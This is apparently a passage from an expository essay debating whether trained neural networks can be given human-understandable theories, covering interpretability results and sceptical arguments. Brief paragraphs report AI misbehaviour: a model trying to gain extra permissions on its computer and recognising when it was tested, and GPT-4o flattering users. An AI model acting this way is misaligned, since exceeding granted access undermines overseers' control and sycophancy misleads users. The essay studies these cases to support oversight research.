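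*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives the clearest result so far. For wide MLPs with random weights, its method estimates the expected output without using samples, and it substantially outperformed sampling in both mathematical analysis and experiments. The Alignment Research Center has since started a public contest to improve on its algorithms, and has developed fairly general methods for a wider class of random problems.

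Random networks have learned nothing, however, so they contain no mechanism to explain. They are also the easy case for this approach, because it is most reasonable to assume that quantities are unrelated when training has not created relationships between them. *competing with sampling*, a summary of one of the centre's posts, mentions progress on trained two-layer MLPs, which are still much simpler than language models. According to the same summary, the centre would accept explanations as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, provided that an algorithm can use them to make estimates.

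### Where the standards conflict

Two groups have tried to combine these standards into a list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect about a dozen "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, and consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important. Their list also includes co-explanation, which means accounting for several facts together. Suppose an explanation gives two events a 50 percent chance each but predicts that they always occur together. The chance of both is then 1/2, compared with 1/4 if the events were independent, so the explanation has log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit of co-explanation.

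They rate compact proofs highly because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity. They are more critical of circuits, since researchers usually study one circuit at a time and have few general laws about which circuits will form. They also wonder whether cataloguing a model's features is much better than naming every beetle in a forest without learning how beetles evolved. A complete record of a network's computations would meet many of their standards, including accuracy, precision and falsifiability. It fails mainly because it is as complicated as the network and predicts nothing new.

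Simon and colleagues set seven requirements for learning mechanics. It should be fundamental (derived from the training procedure), mathematical, predictive, comprehensive (covering training, internal representations and final weights together), intuitive, useful to engineers and safety researchers, and humble (clear about where it stops applying).

No theory is likely to do well on every criterion. The proofs for the largest-number task became shorter only by guaranteeing less. A proof has to cover the worst case, while Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of the average case. An unreadable explanation that gave excellent estimates would satisfy the Alignment Research Center without being intuitive. Wu and colleagues' account is mathematical and precise, but it doesn't derive the networks' structure from training, so it is not fundamental in Simon and colleagues' sense.

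The theory of induction heads by Muşat and colleagues makes a good test case, because it does start from training. These ratings are a matter of judgement:

| Standard | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Good | It follows from the update rule, given some assumptions |
| Mathematical | Good | It proves that training can move the weights in only 19 directions |
| Predictive | Mixed | The predicted learning time was right for the simplified network, but ordinary models need fewer updates with longer texts, not more |
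| Comprehensive | Poor | It covers one mechanism and one artificial task |
| Intuitive | Good | Each part of the network has to wait until another has learned |
| Useful | Poor | It doesn't yet apply to the models that engineers train |
| Humble | Good | It states its assumptions |
| Brief | Good | Three directions describe nearly everything that happens |
| Hard to vary | Good | A different order of learning would not give the same timing |
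| Proved | Mixed | The limit of 19 directions has a proof, but experiments showed that only three of them matter |

The good and poor ratings have the same cause. Muşat and colleagues made strong simplifying assumptions, which let them derive so much but also keep the theory from applying to language models. Adding up the ratings would therefore make the theory look better than it is, because it might lose its brevity and proof if the assumptions were relaxed to make it more comprehensive.

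## Might networks be too complicated for a theory that people can understand?

Muşat and colleagues could keep their theory of induction heads short because they studied a simple network. A theory broad enough to cover a language model may never be short enough for people to understand. Sceptics have several reasons for thinking so. Some count against any theory of a trained network that people could understand, and others only against working on one now.

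### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, the neuroscientist Kording (2011) expected that, with better instruments, the main difficulty in his field would become interpreting data rather than obtaining it. To find out what happens when data are unlimited, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a chip as if it were a brain. They chose the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari game console.

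They argue that the usual methods of neuroscience fail to explain even a simple chip that engineers understand completely, and are unlikely to work any better on brains, so more data alone will not explain the brain. The argument extends to neural networks only if interpretability researchers use similar methods on systems at least as complicated.

The Visual6502 group had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections. A simulation then gave Jonas and Kording the state of every transistor at every moment, which came to about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. The simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play a game, so they recorded the chip while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Some of their results are below. A register is a small store for numbers, and the accumulator holds the result of the current calculation.

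| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several types | There is only one physical type |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 don't matter, 1,560 stop every game, and the other 385 stop one or two | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five examples have no direct connection with brightness |
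| Test whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Registers affect the accumulator, but in Pitfall the accumulator doesn't affect the registers | Each affects the other |
| Summarize all activity in six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip computes |

None of the methods produced the explanation an engineering student would give. The student would say that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the circuit that adds the numbers in two registers, and that this circuit is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

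Some of these mistakes are easy to repeat with neural networks. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong may be part of an adder that the other games didn't need while starting up, rather than something specific to Donkey Kong. Similarly, a neuron that seems responsible for hallucination could be part of a more general mechanism that the other tests didn't need. Labeling a neuron based only on what activates it could be as misleading as labeling a transistor by its response to brightness.

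But Jonas and Kording chose not to write small programs for the chip, because neuroscientists can't do the equivalent with an animal. They thought that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation, and that someone who could control the inputs to one region might be able to find an adder. Interpretability researchers routinely use controlled inputs like these, as Feucht and colleagues did with addition. So the experiment is strong evidence against certain methods, but only weak evidence that a system would be hard to explain if researchers had full access to it.

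Trained networks are harder than the chip in one respect, though. Engineers designed the chip in levels, so a method that doesn't find them has failed. A trained network may have no levels, since nobody designed any, so we can't test a method on it in the same way. Jonas and Kording's advice to try methods first on systems we already understand is therefore at least as good for interpretability as for neuroscience.

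The right summary also depends on the system. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) discusses a linear network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. Researchers can learn these dimensions, and how activity moves through them, by recording the network's spontaneous activity. Six patterns describe this network very well, but the six from the chip left out nearly everything of interest because its transistors are nonlinear and its functions are nested inside one another. Researchers can't tell which of these cases applies just by having all the data.

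### The argument from incompressibility

Another argument is that trained weights have no short description for anyone to find. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that the code for training an image classifier takes fewer than 100 lines, while the trained network has millions of weights. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People can understand a system only if they can describe it compactly.
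2. A network that performs well in a complicated domain must contain much of that domain's detail.
3. This detail has no compact description.
4. So people can't understand the trained weights, and should try to understand the architecture, the objective and the learning rule instead.

They illustrate this with two games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has about 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, plausible games, assuming 800 moves with 100 choices at each. An insight that rules out half of them leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. Playing Go well seems to require a great many rules, and a player who knew only a short list of them would still improve considerably by learning the rest.

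Everyday knowledge similarly includes many facts that no single principle implies. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. People know about roughly 30,000 kinds of object. Lillicrap and Kording also cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2019, researchers could not easily get below about 100,000 parameters, and the smaller networks were no easier to understand.

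At two bytes each, the small network's 100,000 parameters take up 200,000 bytes, about as much as the text of a short novel. People can read that much text because they know what the words mean. The small network is hard to understand because nobody knows what its parameters mean, rather than because there are too many of them.

The third premise holds for the facts a network stores, but it is doubtful for the methods the network uses. A telephone directory can't be usefully summarized, but one sentence can explain how to look up a name. A language model may likewise store a mass of facts about balloons that can't be compressed, yet retrieve them in a way that people can describe. Induction heads copy sequences of any tokens, and their description doesn't get longer as the vocabulary grows. Lillicrap and Kording would probably accept some such cases, since they say good models are possible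 where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves.

*Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes another case, in which Gonçalves and Welchman trained a network to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye. The network has to match points in the two images that show the same point in the world. By tracing the weights, they found that it relied less on detecting correct matches than on suppressing false ones. This explanation is short and surprising, but depth perception is largely geometry, so one would expect a short explanation.

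The hard cases for a theory are skills that work on new examples but that nobody knows how to write down. Simon and colleagues suggest trying to write a function that tells dogs from cats using pixel values. They add that people invented deep learning because such functions are hard to write.

Lillicrap and Kording also anticipate the reply that physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the individual atoms. They answer that atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while every cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The neurons of a trained network differ from atoms in the same ways. This is a good objection to a gas-like theory of what a network computes, but a weaker one to theories of the loss, because the loss is an average over many predictions and a theorist can ignore most of the detail.

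Lillicrap and Kording's alternative, which is to explain the learning rule instead of the weights, also has a weakness. Someone who understands the training code can build more networks and change them sensibly, but can't tell from the code alone what a particular network will do. The weights also depend on the training data, which Lillicrap and Kording consider impossible to summarize. If they are right, explaining the learning rule leaves the incompressible part of the problem unexplained.

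### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take nearly the opposite position. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalize, meaning they perform well on new data. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability would be hopeless without it.

Much of their case is that a network can do well on new data only by using regularities, which also make data compressible. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. A network trained on random answers can memorize them but has nothing to generalize from. A network that generalizes must therefore contain some compressed structure, which researchers might extract.

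This is evidence that networks have structure, but it doesn't show that people could understand it. A network a thousand times smaller than its training text may still have billions of parameters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to people. They accept that some networks memorize answers or use faulty rules of thumb, so the principle doesn't guarantee that everything in a model has a good explanation.

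An experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues shows that a network can predict well without finding the simple law behind its data. According to The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, they used Newton's laws to simulate tens of millions of planetary orbits and trained a transformer on them. It predicted the planets' later positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its answers made no sense, and they implied different laws depending on which part of the data the team examined. The magazine concludes that the transformer had learned a patchwork of rules that worked for the solar systems it was trained on.

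This is evidence against assuming that a network contains the simplest explanation of its data, although testing what a model can learn with further training is an indirect way to find out what it contained beforehand. People could perhaps still understand each rule in the patchwork, but the list might be very long, and it would be a theory of the transformer rather than of gravity.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Lillicrap and Kording are mostly concerned with everything a network has learned, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi are concerned with the algorithms it uses on new cases. The evidence from small networks and from addition in language models favours Ayonrinde and Jaburi, but researchers chose those tasks partly because they expected short explanations. If the quanta model of scaling is right, the complete list of mechanisms is enormous, as Lillicrap and Kording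 would expect.

Measuring how the length of an explanation grows with model size, at a fixed accuracy, would help answer this question. There is little hope for a complete account if the length grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but optimism looks reasonable if it grows much more slowly. The closest data are inneratom-ai's counts of how many neurons a prediction needs. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the number of parameters increases 100-fold and the number of neurons per prediction about 20-fold. That is slower than proportional growth but still fast, and a count of neurons is only a crude stand-in for the length of an explanation.

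### Are better models always harder to understand?

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* describes AI models as complex systems, with emergent properties that their individual parts lack. On this view, the complexity that makes models powerful also makes them opaque, so the best models will be the hardest to understand.

Potts (2025) answers arguments of this kind in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He argues that they should therefore be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. He accepts that current methods may fail, but sees that as a reason to look for better ones.

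This is a fair reply to the claim that such a theory is impossible, but people designed only the training procedure, not the mechanisms it produces. The comparison with biology also lowers the standard of success. Biologists have the theory of evolution, some general principles and a vast number of separately studied mechanisms, but no short theory of everything a cell does. Researchers could plausibly come to understand networks in the same way, but that would fall well short of a single compact theory.

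More powerful networks aren't always harder to understand, either. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, design changes that engineers had introduced to help networks learn also made its last layer understandable.

### Less than 0.01 percent

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026) reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, that the field so far understands under 0.01 percent of what happens inside leading models. He was responding to Cammarata's essay, which he said gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles in one model have a single main function.

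Both could be right. Suppose that 90 percent of labels are correct, that errors are independent, and that one wrong label makes an account of a prediction fail. An account involving 10 neurons would then be correct 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and one involving 88 neurons less than 0.01 percent of the time. This calculation exaggerates the effect of wrong labels, since a single one rarely ruins an explanation. But an account can also fail when every label is correct, because labels don't explain how the neurons interact.

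An autoencoder can also score well on a performance measure while missing most of a model's features. Bushnaq notes that it could miss half or even 90 percent of them and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. A researcher could therefore report that an autoencoder recovered more than 90 percent of the loss when it had found a tenth of the features.

Hilton's number is useful as a warning, but it is a poor measurement because it is unclear from the summary whether it is a percentage of mechanisms, connections, behaviour or something else. His organization's goal of estimating a network's outputs at least as well as sampling does would be easier to test, because researchers could compare the two methods' errors directly.

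Low coverage also doesn't show that a complete account is impossible. Going from 0.01 percent to 100 percent is a 10,000-fold increase, or a little over 13 doublings. AI agents might manage that if the remaining parts were like the ones already explained. But the remaining parts are probably different, because researchers have mostly published the cases that worked, as Lindsey and colleagues did with their graphs.

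### The pragmatic and ambitious camps

Even if a complete account is possible, pursuing it may be a poor use of time. The argument is that such an account is a long way off, while problems such as dishonest or dangerous models are urgent, and researchers can make progress on them with partial knowledge. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that he wanted to bring "much-needed nuance and pragmatism" to the debate. Nanda led the work on modular addition, which produced one of the most complete explanations of any network. But starting in December 2025, he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind shifted from full reverse engineering to targeted, practical work.

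Simon and colleagues describe a field split between an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants interventions for particular cases.

The pragmatic camp can point to the disappointing record of sparse autoencoders. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recounts that different teams got different maps of the same model, and that tools built on the maps, such as lie detectors, generally did no better than simpler methods. Probes are among the simplest of these methods. Anthropic used one to estimate how often its model Claude Mythos Preview recognized that it was being tested, and got figures between 8 and 17 percent without needing to know how the model recognized a test.

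But the same model also provides an argument for the ambitious camp. Anthropic investigated cases in which the model took overly aggressive actions, such as trying to gain extra permissions on the computer it was running on. Autoencoder features for security risks and unsafe code were active at the time. Blocking these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had been helping to prevent risky actions. The features were labeled accurately, but choosing the right intervention also required knowing what the rest of the model did with them. A pragmatist could answer that Anthropic discovered this problem by blocking the features, which took much less work than working out the whole circuit would have.

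Potts defends theory more broadly, comparing people who doubt that AI needs scientific theories to structural engineers who say they don't need models of wind shear. He lists improvements that came from looking inside networks. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysis to find a better image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads later led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. These examples show that interpretability can be useful, but none required a complete account of a network.

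Potts concedes a good deal on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, people noticed from its behaviour. Developers fixed it by changing its later training and its standing instructions, as far as the public knows without analysing its circuits. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on large teams of people and AIs trying to expose its weaknesses. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to fail eventually.

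Cammarata replies to the pragmatists that a complete account may take much less work than they think. He argues that the field gave up on studying networks directly because they looked like tangled knots, and that AI agents can now test large numbers of explanations of neurons and circuits. Whether he is right depends on how much of the computation happens in combinations of neurons, which is still unsettled.

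### Will AI understand networks first?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written of the "tantalizing possibility" that people could understand AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. A sceptic could argue that if rapid progress soon makes AI better than people at scientific theory, AI will explain neural networks first, and human theorists are wasting their time.

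Simon and colleagues give three answers. First, theory is already useful, so work done now can bring benefits soon. Second, AI is unlikely to solve the problem suddenly and on its own, and they expect breakthroughs to come first from scientists working with AI. Third, people will have to oversee AI systems unless they trust the systems to oversee themselves, and a theory that people can understand would help.

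The first answer is true of a few results, such as the rule for scaling learning rates. The second is a forecast and the most likely to become outdated, because AI agents already choose and run the experiments in some surveys of neurons, and the human share of the work is shrinking. The third answer holds even if an AI system writes the theory, since people who rely on the theory for oversight need some way to check it.

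Checking a theory is often easier than inventing one. People could test an AI-written theory on networks that weren't used to develop it, or have a simple program verify a proof about a network's accuracy, without following every step. But a good record of predictions gives people only what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call extrinsic reasons to believe a theory, the kind they would have for believing an oracle that has usually been right. These reasons are weakest in unfamiliar situations, where safety researchers most need a theory.

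AI interpreters already raise this problem in a small way. Researchers can train one model to read another's activations and describe them in ordinary language. Astral Codex Ten considers the results impressive but notes that the interpreter can't explain how it arrives at its descriptions, and tends to guess when it doesn't have the answer. Researchers who use an interpreter get information about the first model by relying on a second model they don't understand.

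### A theory that only machines can use

Lillicrap and Kording suggest that superhuman AI might one day understand a network that no person could. Whether its theory would count as an explanation depends partly on why people want explanations. The Transmitter defines a theory as a short description that accounts for many observations, and argues that the feeling of understanding comes from being able to run the theory in one's head. By that standard, a theory too large for anyone to run in their head could give people accurate predictions but no understanding. The magazine says the public probably wouldn't object, as long as the predictions led to new treatments.

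Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who studies AI as a tool for physics, expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, probably in the near future. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", because the purpose of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he also thinks that new tools, perhaps including AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

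Krenn's hope depends on why a theory is hard to understand. A theory may be too long for anyone to remember even though each part makes sense. Engineers already handle modern microprocessors, which have billions of transistors, by studying one part at a time and trusting a summary of the rest. A community of people could still understand the network through such a theory, even if no one person could. But if the individual steps use concepts that people don't have, an AI system might have a real explanation, with general laws that predict new cases, while people would have only its predictions.

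People can learn some concepts from neural networks, though. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had chess grandmasters study puzzles that illustrated concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing program, without verbal explanations. They got better at such puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind the program's moves, though it is hard to judge how fully. Grandmasters are probably the best students for this, and chess has clear right and wrong answers. A player can also learn to use an idea without knowing how AlphaZero computes it, so the experiment is better evidence that people can learn a network's concepts than that they can learn how the network works.
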